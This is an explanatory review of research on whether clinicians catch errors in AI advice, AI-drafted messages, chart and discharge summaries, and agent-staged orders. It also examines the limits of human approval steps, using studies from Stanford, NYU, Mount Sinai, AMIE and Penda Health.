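| Rosbach and colleagues | About half substantially wrong | Yes | Harmful reversals among all assessments |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 2.3% | Yes | Harmful adoptions among all assisted readings |

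Harm measured as a share of all decisions will be small whenever the AI is rarely wrong, even if clinicians follow every error. This explains part of the difference between the 0.2 percent in lung pathology and the results for mammograms. Frequent errors may also make participants more careful than a clinician who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions and may not expect the next one to be wrong.

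The difficulty of a task determines whether a clinician can check the advice. A pharmacist can look up a documented allergy in seconds, but a pathologist has no time to count every cell on a slide. Research reviewed by Liu, Han and colleagues found that people defer more as verification gets harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. An approval screen can likewise make correcting more work than accepting if it takes one click to accept an order and several to change it.

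Clinicians who answer before they see the advice can compare it with their own judgement, while those who see it first may never form one. Rosbach's participants were in between, since they had answered at least two weeks earlier and may have forgotten what they said. A doctor who opens an agent's staged order usually hasn't recorded an answer beforehand, so nobody can calculate her resistance rate. A hospital could instead measure how many deliberately wrong orders clinicians approve in a test system.

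More experienced participants relied less on the AI in all three studies that examined experience, but the size of the effect varied widely. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study misread more than half of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong, while residents with a few years of training were hardly affected in the later breast-imaging study. The residents were probably not better readers, but they had written findings to compare with the estimate, whereas the radiologists had to interpret an ambiguous image. In Rosbach's study, reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience.

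The same study tested time pressure by giving the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Harmful reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 each, but with so few reversals the study could easily have missed a difference. When harmful reversals did occur, the experts' estimates were an average of 27.8 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Average reliance on the AI also rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. A countdown is a poor imitation of the pressure on a ward, which comes from a long list of patients and constant interruptions.

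### From staged cases to hospital work

Experiments with staged cases can show that wrong advice causes wrong decisions, because the researchers know the correct answer and choose at random who gets the wrong advice. A hospital could not safely do this with real patients. The experiments have found this effect in different specialties and with different kinds of software, often enough that a hospital should not assume its clinicians are immune.

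Experiments with wrong advice cannot show how many wrong orders would get through in practice. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 orders a week for clinicians to sign, 20 of them wrong, and clinicians in an experiment accepted 60 percent of wrong proposals. At that rate, they would sign 12 wrong orders a week. But if 30 percent of the proposals in the experiment were wrong, the participants had more reason to be careful than clinicians who see mistakes in only 2 percent of orders, so the true number could be higher. It could also be lower, because clinicians on a ward know their patients, can ask them questions and are responsible for what happens to them.

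A written case also puts the relevant facts on a page or two, whereas in a hospital the fact that contradicts an order may be in a letter nobody has opened. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of diagnostic help from language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. Few have tested advice that arrives while a doctor is still questioning the patient. Most of the experiments described here ask for a diagnosis or a rating, but a person approving an agent's order also has to check the drug, the dose and the timing.

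There is much less evidence from working clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some physicians saw patients with help from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers trained a classifier to tell these physicians' notes from those written without PreA, and it did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's text. The result is reassuring about copying, but it does not show what a physician would do with a wrong assessment, because the trial did not deliberately supply any.

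An older study of electrocardiograms, which *Black Box Warning* also cites, shows that accepted errors can affect treatment. When software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, clinicians accepted its reading in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart rhythm or prevent clots. An electrocardiogram normally shows the software's reading on the same page as the tracing, so the clinicians could probably see the evidence against the diagnosis.

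## Whether clinicians catch errors in AI summaries, notes and drafted messages

A doctor who doubts an AI summary of a patient's chart has to open the chart to check it, which she used the summary to avoid doing. She cannot check the summary at a glance, as she could an electrocardiogram.

Studies of whether clinicians catch errors in AI-written clinical text have produced very different results. In a simulation, physicians let through about two thirds of the faulty messages they saw. In a hospital pilot, the doctors who used AI summaries rated 88 percent of them as harmless even before editing. Much of the difference arises because the simulation's researchers knew where the errors were, while the pilot's researchers could count only those the doctors noticed.

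### Why a summary is hard to check

To check an agent's drug recommendation, a clinician compares the drug and dose with a few known facts, such as the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines. When checking a summary, she can catch a false statement by looking it up in the notes. Finding relevant information that the summary left out takes much more work, because she has to read the notes and check whether the summary includes each important fact.

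Suppose a chart contains 200 notes and its summary makes 12 statements. A clinician can check the statements with 12 searches, but finding omissions means reading all 200 notes, after which the clinician no longer needs the summary. Finding omissions takes the most reading for patients with long histories, for whom a summary is most useful.

The clinician would not read all 200 notes without a summary either. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which clinicians spent just over five minutes reviewing each chart. A gap in the summary makes things worse only if she would have found the missing fact in those five minutes and the summary led her to stop looking.

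Kahl and colleagues had ten physicians at UC San Diego try Epic's summarizing tool on recent patient records in a test environment. The physicians' comments on 147 summaries included 46 reports of missing information and only five of false statements. One physician complained that a summary did not mention a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it summarized did. In another case, according to the physician's comment, a cardiology note described a narrowed heart valve as severe and the summary called it moderate. (Kahl and colleagues reverse the two words when they discuss the case.)

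The tool ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and could handle so little text at once that one physician got a summary of only two notes. Newer models can take in far more, but the transplant assessment was in a note that the tool had processed, so a larger capacity would not have guaranteed that the summary included it.

Both counts cover only what the physicians noticed. Kahl and colleagues consider missing information harder to detect than false statements. If they are right, the true gap between the two is even wider than 46 to five. The vendor's form required physicians to mark each summary as positive or negative, but they criticized some of the summaries they marked positive in their comments, so the ratings alone would have hidden some of the problems.

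An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York measured how much of the record a newer tool, Epic's IP Insights, uses. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the study covered 706 summaries that the tool wrote for 445 encounters across seven hospitals. On average, the tool drew on 5.8 percent of the available notes, which would be about 12 notes in the 200-note chart.

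Yesil Science goes too far in calling this cherry-picking, because hospital notes repeat each other heavily and the latest progress note may contain most of what matters. But a reader cannot tell from the summary whether the other notes held anything important. The reader also sees only one of several possible versions. When Bodanki and colleagues had the tool summarize the same material again, only 37.9 percent of 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning, so a fact missing from one summary might have appeared if the reader had run the tool again.

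Their figure for false statements needs more caution. They split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 short statements, and an AI detector flagged 11.79 percent as false, or about seven in a typical summary of 60 statements. Physicians had validated the detector on only five summaries, where they agreed with it on about 97 percent of statements. The rate also weights trivial and dangerous errors equally.

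Nearly all of the surveyed clinicians who had used the tool found it easy to use, but only 45.9 percent felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. The others may well check more, but their survey answers cannot show what they check or what they find.

### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

A drafted reply to a patient should be easier to check than a chart summary because it is short and the physician can read the patient's question alongside it. Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians check these replies in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending".

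Four of the drafts contained errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typo in a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can kill without prompt treatment.

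For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with it adequately, according to epocrates. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that only one corrected all four.

The seriousness of an error seems to have made little difference to whether physicians caught it. Only five caught the error in the draft about the child, though a doctor could have spotted it from the patient's message and ordinary medical knowledge, without searching a long chart.

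Seven to nine of the physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft without editing it. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft without correcting the error, perhaps to shorten it or make it friendlier. A hospital that counts edited drafts as checked drafts would overestimate how many errors its physicians catch.

Biro and colleagues suggest several reasons the physicians missed errors. Most of the drafts were sound, which may have made the physicians complacent. A plausible answer can also keep a reader from thinking of others, so a physician who starts from "stomach virus" may never consider diabetes. The physicians may also have been tired and glad of the help. The experiment did not vary any of these conditions, so it cannot show which mattered most.

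Afterwards, 19 of the 20 physicians described the drafts as helpful, 18 said they trusted them, and 15 agreed that the drafts were safe to use. This is understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error and the physicians had missed most of the errors in the other four. But they had just sent two or three faulty replies each, on average, so asking clinicians whether a tool is safe does not reveal the errors they have missed.

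All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study did not measure how often they would have missed the clot or the ketoacidosis when writing replies themselves, though some probably would have. The comparison with unaided writing is less favourable to the AI for the typing error and the outdated vaccine advice, because physicians writing from scratch would have had no faulty text to overlook, though they could have made their own mistakes.

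### What remains after editing

Doctors have more to check when the draft describes an entire hospital stay. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened to the patient in hospital. For each of 100 admissions to NYU Langone Health, they had one version written by a physician and one by a language model inside the EHR. Ten residents had ten minutes to review a patient's record and three minutes to edit each version, without knowing whether a physician or the model had written it.

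The residents changed 31.5 percent of the AI text and 44.8 percent of the physicians' text. Senior doctors, who also did not know which text was AI-written, then compared the edited versions. They judged the AI versions more complete and about as concise and coherent, but found more statements in them that had no basis in the record.

The AI versions therefore still had more false statements than the others after editing. The residents were probably not deferring to a machine, because nobody had told them which version came from one. The AI drafts may have looked more finished and given the residents fewer reasons to stop and check. In *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's Hospital Review), Small warned that AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct".

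The difference was about one point on a ten-point comparative scale, which can't be converted into a number of false statements or a measure of harm to patients. Subramanian and Rosner (2025) point out in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* that the residents editing the summaries had never met the patients, and that ten minutes with an unfamiliar record may be too little to find subtle errors. A doctor who has treated the patient all week would have an advantage, but one who takes over on the morning of discharge would be in much the same position as the residents.

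Subramanian and Rosner also worry that AI drafts could lead people to make more documentation errors. An earlier study, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, gives some grounds for this. Reviewers of 100 hospital stays liked the AI and physician summaries equally well, but the AI summaries were more likely to contain errors. Overall, the errors had little potential for harm, and the study concludes that hospitals might reasonably use such drafts "after human review". Small and colleagues tested roughly that arrangement and found that some errors remained after review.

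### The Stanford discharge summaries

Doctors at Stanford Health Care have used a similar tool, MedAgentBrief, for patients in their care. It runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, it writes a draft from the patient's admission history and latest note, revises it by going through the notes in order, and adds citations to reduce made-up content. Each night it emailed a new draft to the doctor in charge, who could use or ignore it.

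The pilot ran on one ward from August to October 2025 with 11 hospitalists, doctors who specialize in hospital care. *JAMA Network Open* published the results on 8 May 2026 (Stanford, 2026). The tool wrote 1,274 drafts across 384 discharges, and the doctors used its text in 219 of the final summaries (57 percent).

The doctors gave feedback on 100 summaries. They reported missing information in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They were also asked to rate the possible harm if the summary had gone out unedited. *MedAgentBrief*, the team's conference abstract, gives the full breakdown.

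| Rating of the unedited summary | Summaries out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No potential for harm | 88 |
| Mild harm, unlikely | 9 |
| Mild harm, likely | 1 |
| Mild harm, extremely likely | 1 |
| Moderate harm, likely | 1 |

Two independent investigators reviewed the last of these and judged that it posed no risk. This is a good result for an uncorrected draft, and it comes from real patients whose doctors knew them. Knowing the patient helps most with omissions, because a doctor who remembers a change of treatment can notice that it is missing without rereading the chart.

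But the people who rated the summaries were also their users, and they gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they had used but only 12 of the 165 they had not. If they rejected some drafts for being poor, the rated sample looks better than the tool's output as a whole. The sample is also small. Even if the team had picked the 100 summaries at random, finding no severe harm among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, or about 11 of the 384 discharges.

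The doctors' impressions of time saved suggest how inaccurate a user's judgement can be. More than 65 percent believed the tool saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary, which is longer than a typical summary had taken before. The EHR logs showed a drop from about 11 minutes to about 8, which was not statistically significant. The doctors may have judged harm better than time, but the pilot had no comparable outside measure for the other 99 ratings.

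TechTarget quotes the study as finding that the missing content was "identifiable during physician review" and did not alter immediate management decisions. The first finding is true almost by definition, because the study counted only the gaps that physicians identified during review, not any they missed.

Some of the gaps they did report could matter more to the next doctor than to the one who rated them. Several summaries did not make clear that the diagnosis was uncertain or that another was still possible. For example, a hospital team might treat a breathless patient for pneumonia without ruling out heart failure, and only pneumonia might be mentioned in the summary. The hospitalist knows about the doubt and may see little harm in the wording, but the patient's family doctor has only the summary and may treat another chest infection if the breathlessness returns.

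The pilot's hallucination rate is far below Mount Sinai's. Stanford's doctors reported hallucinations in two summaries out of 100, while the Mount Sinai detector flagged about seven unsupported statements per summary. MedAgentBrief may really be much better, since it takes in every signed physician note from the admission and checks its drafts against them. But a program that examines every statement will also flag things that a busy doctor passes over, and some of those flags will be false alarms. Running the detector and collecting doctors' reports on the same summaries would show how much of the difference comes from how the errors were counted.

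Hospitals may still want the tool because it may reduce burnout. The doctors' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, though it rose for two of the ten who answered both surveys. The team attributes the benefit mainly to "cognitive offloading", meaning that the doctors no longer had to piece together the story of each stay themselves. But doctors also notice missing information by doing that work, so skipping it may both reduce burnout and make omissions harder to catch. The pilot can't show whether doctors missed more errors this way, because the team's harm ratings concern the drafts and it did not count the errors in the edited summaries that went out.

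### Notes written from a conversation

An AI note-taker works from speech, so a chart search may not reveal its mistakes. Only the people who were in the room can notice that the note omits a symptom, and only while they remember it. The doctor is most likely to catch errors if she signs the note soon after the visit. The rheumatologist whose note-taker wrote "Continue tacrolimus" could recognize the error because she had just decided to stop the drug.

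Asgari and colleagues measured how often AI-drafted notes contain errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental versions of a note-writing system. They classified 1.47 percent as hallucinations and judged 44 percent of those significant, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. The omission rate was 3.45 percent.

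The 1.47 percent rate sounds low because it is per sentence. According to Kahl and colleagues, the sentences came from 450 notes, so a note had about 29 of them on average. There was roughly one significant hallucination for every five notes. At that rate, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would receive drafts containing about four. If she caught two thirds of them, at least one would remain in the notes she signed, and if she caught only a third, as the physicians in Biro's simulation did, two or three would remain.

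The calculation uses a rate of catching errors from a different task, and Asgari's average combines results from better and worse versions of the system, so the calculation does not predict how a commercial note-taker performs. To count the errors that remain after clinicians sign the notes, researchers would have to compare the signed notes with recordings of the visits, which is impossible where a clinic has deleted the recordings.

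When a heart attack patient needs to move to another hospital, physicians at the two hospitals first discuss the case by telephone. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters compared AI summaries of such calls with what the physicians had said. Several times, a summary recorded a drug as given when a physician had said it was under consideration or ready to give. The raters noted missing test results, history and examination findings more often than inaccuracies, but they also praised the summaries for leaving out unimportant parts of the conversation.

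If a summary wrongly says that a transferred patient has already had a drug, the receiving doctor may decide not to give it. The entry looks normal because patients in this situation often do get such drugs before transfer. The physician who made the call could easily correct it, but she is at the other hospital and the summary isn't written for her.

### Evidence that clinicians are selective

Clinicians do not accept every AI-drafted message. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used before sending them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that staff at one New York health system used 19.4 percent of drafts, based on the system's audit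 logs.

These figures suggest that clinicians don't approve whatever appears on the screen. Biro's physicians had to deal with 18 drafts in a simulation, whereas in practice a doctor can ignore a draft and write her own reply. Some evidence also suggests that clinicians choose well. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers a study in which clinicians' decisions to use a draft correlated strongly with quantitative measures of the draft.

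Low use of drafts does not by itself show that clinicians are catching errors. Suppose a system writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of them faulty, and clinicians use 200. If they choose drafts for tone and length, regardless of accuracy, about ten of the 200 will be faulty, the same 5 percent as in the full set. Clinicians reduce that share only if they reject faulty drafts more often than sound ones. Even then, they still have to find the errors in the drafts they keep.

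A Dartmouth study includes an example of a physician correcting an AI-drafted message. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The portal's AI drafted a reply suggesting that the medication might require some adjustment in her diet. The physician deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes the study, which analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians.

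The researchers found that AI drafts were often too long, omitted follow-up questions, or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, said that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on short messages, but that a draft needing changes to 75 percent of its text may take longer to fix than writing a new reply. Doctors therefore have good reason to discard such a draft, and some reason to leave a doubtful sentence alone when the rest of a draft is acceptable.

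The Dartmouth team measured quality by how closely a draft matched what physicians write. This is a sensible way to estimate how much editing a draft needs, but it treats the physician's reply as correct. If a physician overlooked a child's ketoacidosis, a draft that also overlooked it would score well. The study can therefore identify drafts that physicians would want to change, but not errors that they would miss.

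*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of PreA, a pre-consultation chatbot. The trial was unusually large for this field, with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. It offers a different kind of reassurance, because a classifier found almost no trace of the chatbot in physicians' notes.

However, physicians in the trial read the chatbot's report on the patient's own phone, which the researchers chose to prevent direct copying into the notes. The physicians spent an average of 15 seconds on the report. When an agent drafts text in the EHR, by contrast, the text is already in place and the physician has to act to remove it.

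Physicians could also have adopted the chatbot's conclusions in their own words. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features. Its diagnosis agreed with the physician's in 66.7 percent of the cases examined and disagreed in less than 6 percent. The physician's entry was blank in the rest, so the two agreed in more than nine out of ten cases that could be compared. They may have agreed because the chatbot was right or because the physicians followed it, and the trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

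Its other tests would not have picked up an occasional wrong diagnosis either. The researchers compared how many diagnoses, tests and treatments the physicians recorded, so a physician who replaced a correct diagnosis with the chatbot's incorrect one would still have recorded one diagnosis. If 5 percent of the 576 assisted notes in the analysis had contained such an error, the roughly 29 affected notes would have covered unrelated conditions and had no common wording for a classifier to detect.

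A more direct test would give two groups of clinicians the same chart, with a complete summary for one group and a summary missing one important fact for the other, and compare their orders. Biro's simulation came close for messages, because the reply a physician sent was itself the decision. The NYU and Stanford studies assessed only the quality of the text. Neither tested whether the next doctor to read a faulty summary would open the record, ask the patient, or treat the summary as complete.

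## The human approval step: the case for it and the trials of it

An approval step makes a clinician the last check on an agent's work. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians in that position missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Catching the other third still prevents harm. The value of approval depends on how a hospital organizes the review and whether reviewers have what they need to disagree with the agent.

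### Five kinds of review

Hospitals and regulators use the phrase "human in the loop" for arrangements that protect patients to very different degrees.

| Design | What a person reviews | Before the action takes effect? | What gets through most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on each action | Every staged order, one at a time | Yes | Errors the reviewer overlooks |
| Batch sign-off | A list of orders, approved together | Yes | An unusual order among routine ones |
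| Exceptions only | Orders that a rule or a model flags | Yes, if flagged | Errors that nothing flags |
| Review afterwards | Some or all completed actions | No | Harm that occurs before the review |
| Full review, then sampling | The first cases, then a sample | Only at first | Rare errors, and new ones after the early cases |

Batch sign-off saves the most clicks. If an agent stages 20 potassium orders overnight, a doctor can approve them all at once, but a patient with failing kidneys looks the same on the list as the other 19.

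Review after an agent has acted can be quick. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth company Alan Health. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. This keeps errors from lasting long, but a doctor has to be available whenever patients are chatting.

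Sampling is better at measuring errors than at stopping them. Suppose a system issues 1,000 renewals, 50 of them wrong, and a physician reviews 100 of them at random. Her sample contains about five of the wrong renewals. If she spots all five, she learns that the error rate is about 5 percent, but the other 45 or so stay in force. If she spots only 30 percent of the errors in her sample, she finds one or two and concludes that the rate is about 1.5 percent.

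### What the reviewer needs

The case for approval assumes that the clinician sees each action and the evidence for it before the action takes effect, has time to compare the two, judges the action for herself, and can easily refuse it. An error then reaches the patient only if both the agent and the clinician make it, but each of these conditions can fail on its own.

A staged order guarantees that the clinician can see the action in time, but it does not help when the agent omits an action, such as the cardiology referral in the adrenal case.

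The evidence for refusing an order is often not on the screen. The doctor who received the antibiotic order could have refused it, but she saw no reason to because the letter that mentioned warfarin was stored elsewhere.

Doctors have little time to review staged orders. A doctor who receives 60 a day and spends two minutes on each needs two hours. Spending 20 seconds on each would take her 20 minutes in total, but she would only have time to read the drug and the dose, not to open a letter. Hospitals adopt agents largely to save clinicians' time, so they have a reason to keep reviews short.

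Clinicians find it hard to judge independently when they see the agent's answer first. The experiments on automation bias showed that wrong advice can sway even experienced clinicians.

Refusing an order takes more work than accepting it, and the doctor may also have to explain the change to a colleague or patient. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi that was designing an AI tool to comment on clinicians' decisions. Penda first considered running the tool when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Penda moved the checks earlier, to when the clinician finishes a section of the record.

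### Thirty-five errors in a thousand

If an agent makes *N* proposals, a share *e* of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, then *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) errors pass. With 1,000 proposals, a 5 percent error rate and a 30 percent catch rate, reviewers stop 15 of the 50 errors and 35 pass. These figures are invented, although the catch rate is close to what Biro's physicians achieved.

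| Situation | Proposals | Share wrong | Share of errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 5% | 30% | 35 |
| Volume doubles, attention holds | 2,000 | 5% | 30% | 70 |
| Volume doubles, attention falls | 2,000 | 5% | 15% | 85 |
| Better agent, attention holds | 1,000 | 2% | 30% | 14 |
| Better agent, attention falls | 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 18 |

If the agents' proposals double in volume and the hospital adds no reviewers, each proposal gets half the review time. If the catch rate also halves, reviewers still stop only 15 errors, and 50 more get through than before.

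The last two rows are more encouraging. Reviewers who seldom see a mistake may stop looking for one, but in this example the agent improves enough to outweigh their loss of attention. This would not be true if the remaining mistakes were the most dangerous ones.

The formula leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. At the starting point, 950 proposals are right. If reviewers wrongly change 1 percent of those, they add nine or ten errors while removing 15. At 1.6 percent, they would add as many as they remove. The two kinds of error may not be equally serious, since a wrong refusal often causes only a delay. But a hospital that counts only the errors caught will overrate its reviewers.

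Extra reviewers should help. If a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each caught 30 percent of errors independently, about 17 of the 50 would pass, instead of 35 with one reviewer. In practice the reviewers are rarely independent, because each knows that the others have looked or will look.

### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

In July 2013 a nurse at a teaching hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ tablets of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic from the warfarin example, when he should have had one. Robert Wachter, a physician at the same university, reconstructed the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

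The boy weighed 38.6 kilograms, and the hospital required doctors to order doses by weight for patients under 40 kilograms. The resident's first order came to 193 milligrams, which did not match the 160-milligram tablet, so a pharmacist asked her to order 160 milligrams instead. She typed 160, but the field was still set to milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied 160 by his weight and produced a dose of more than 6,000 milligrams.

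The resident and the pharmacist each received an overdose warning and dismissed it. A robot packed the tablets. The nurse, who was covering an unfamiliar ward, thought the number of tablets was strange. But the barcode scanner confirmed that they matched the order, and she knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved it. The boy had a seizure but survived.

The resident, the pharmacist and the nurse could each see the dose before the patient swallowed it, and 38½ tablets was plainly absurd without any further information. But their checks were not independent. The pharmacist believed that he and the resident had just agreed on one tablet. The nurse trusted both of them and the scanner, which compares tablets with the order but cannot tell whether the order makes sense. An agent's report of "no interactions" can reassure a doctor in the same way, because the doctor may mistake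 a narrow check for a general one.

The warnings had also become much less effective. Wachter reports that the hospital's pharmacists saw alerts on nearly half of all medication orders.

Clinicians routinely dismiss medication alerts. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found override rates of 49 to 96 percent. Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts from American outpatient care in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Clinicians overrode 53 percent of them, and reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate.

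The results for particular alerts are more informative than the average. Clinicians overrode about 77 percent of allergy alerts and 78 percent of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers considered 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12 percent of the kidney overrides. Clinicians were thus dismissing mostly useless warnings and mostly useful ones at nearly the same rate, so a hospital could not have distinguished them by override rates alone.

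The override rates do not predict how many bad orders clinicians will sign, because doctors reject a machine's advice when they override an alert and accept it when they sign an agent's order, although each action is the quickest way to get on with the work.

### A physician behind AMIE

Google's researchers have tested an approval step designed around a language model from the start. Vedadi and colleagues tested guardrailed AMIE, a version of Google's research system for diagnostic conversations. It interviews the patient by text but must not give a diagnosis or advice, and a second agent screens every reply for advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reviews these later, when she chooses, and none of it goes to the patient until she decides.

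The physician saw the full transcript of the interview on the left of her screen, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. She could edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. She was better equipped than reviewers in most approval steps, because the evidence was beside the proposal and came from a single conversation.

Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Each case went to AMIE, a primary care physician with a few years of experience, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. None of them was allowed to give advice. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed their work without knowing who had conducted each interview. Independent physicians then rated the results.

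The reviewers sent AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3 percent of cases, the same rate as for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The rate for the junior physicians was 80 percent. The independent raters rated the overall quality of AMIE's work, including the reviewer's edits and decision, favourably in 68.3 percent of cases, compared with 43.3 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 35 percent for the junior physicians.

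These results support AMIE's interviews more than they support the review. The reviewers' edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in about four of the 60 cases and lowered it in 13. Across the ratings of diagnosis and management, edited notes were not significantly better than unedited ones. In most cases the raters also thought the reviewers had not edited the notes appropriately. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that part of the disagreement was about purpose, since a reviewer may shorten a note for the patient or for billing while a rater wants it complete. Some of the lower ratings may therefore not reflect clinical mistakes.

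The approval rate does not measure diagnostic accuracy. When a language model graded the diagnoses, AMIE's leading diagnosis matched the intended condition in 49 of 60 cases (81.7 percent). Reviewers sent 56 messages, so at least seven concerned patients for whom the leading diagnosis did not match. Some of those messages may still have been safe, because the correct condition was often further down the list or the plan included the right test.

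Reviewers did better with statements that contradicted the transcript. A qualitative analysis found that AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details about as often as the human clinicians' notes, and that the reviewers consistently corrected them. In one clinically significant case, AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer could find this kind of error by rereading one conversation, but it would be harder to do so with 200 notes.

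Oversight took about 60 percent of the time that physicians had spent on full consultations by text in an earlier study. That is a real saving, although the earlier study used different physicians. Careful review still takes time, and a hospital that expects approval to take a few seconds is planning a different kind of review from the one in this trial. In interviews, several reviewers described the work as demanding, and AMIE's long notes added to the effort.

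The trial involved no real patients, no orders placed in a health record and no planted errors, so it does not measure what share of errors reviewers catch. The reviewers also knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda's tool, AI Consult, reverses the roles, so the clinician makes the decision and a language model reviews it. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. As a clinical officer fills in the record, the model checks each section and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow offers advice that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change anything.

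The tool therefore tests two parts of the case for approval: what clinicians do with advice after they have made their own decision, and whether a compulsory click makes them reconsider.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. By the study's figures, about 49 percent of their visits had a treatment error, compared with about 57 percent for clinicians without it. In follow-up calls, the share of patients who felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. Some of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which paid for the study and supplied the model.

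At first, the red alerts had almost no effect. The tool also ran silently for clinicians who could not see it, so the researchers could compare how often visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. The rate started at 35 to 40 percent in both groups, even though clinicians who could see the tool had to acknowledge its warnings.

Penda then made the tool faster, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote it, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among the others. Because Penda made these changes together, the study cannot show which mattered most, but it suggests that a mandatory click accomplishes little by itself.

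*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later randomized trial that followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. No serious adverse event appeared related to the tool, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

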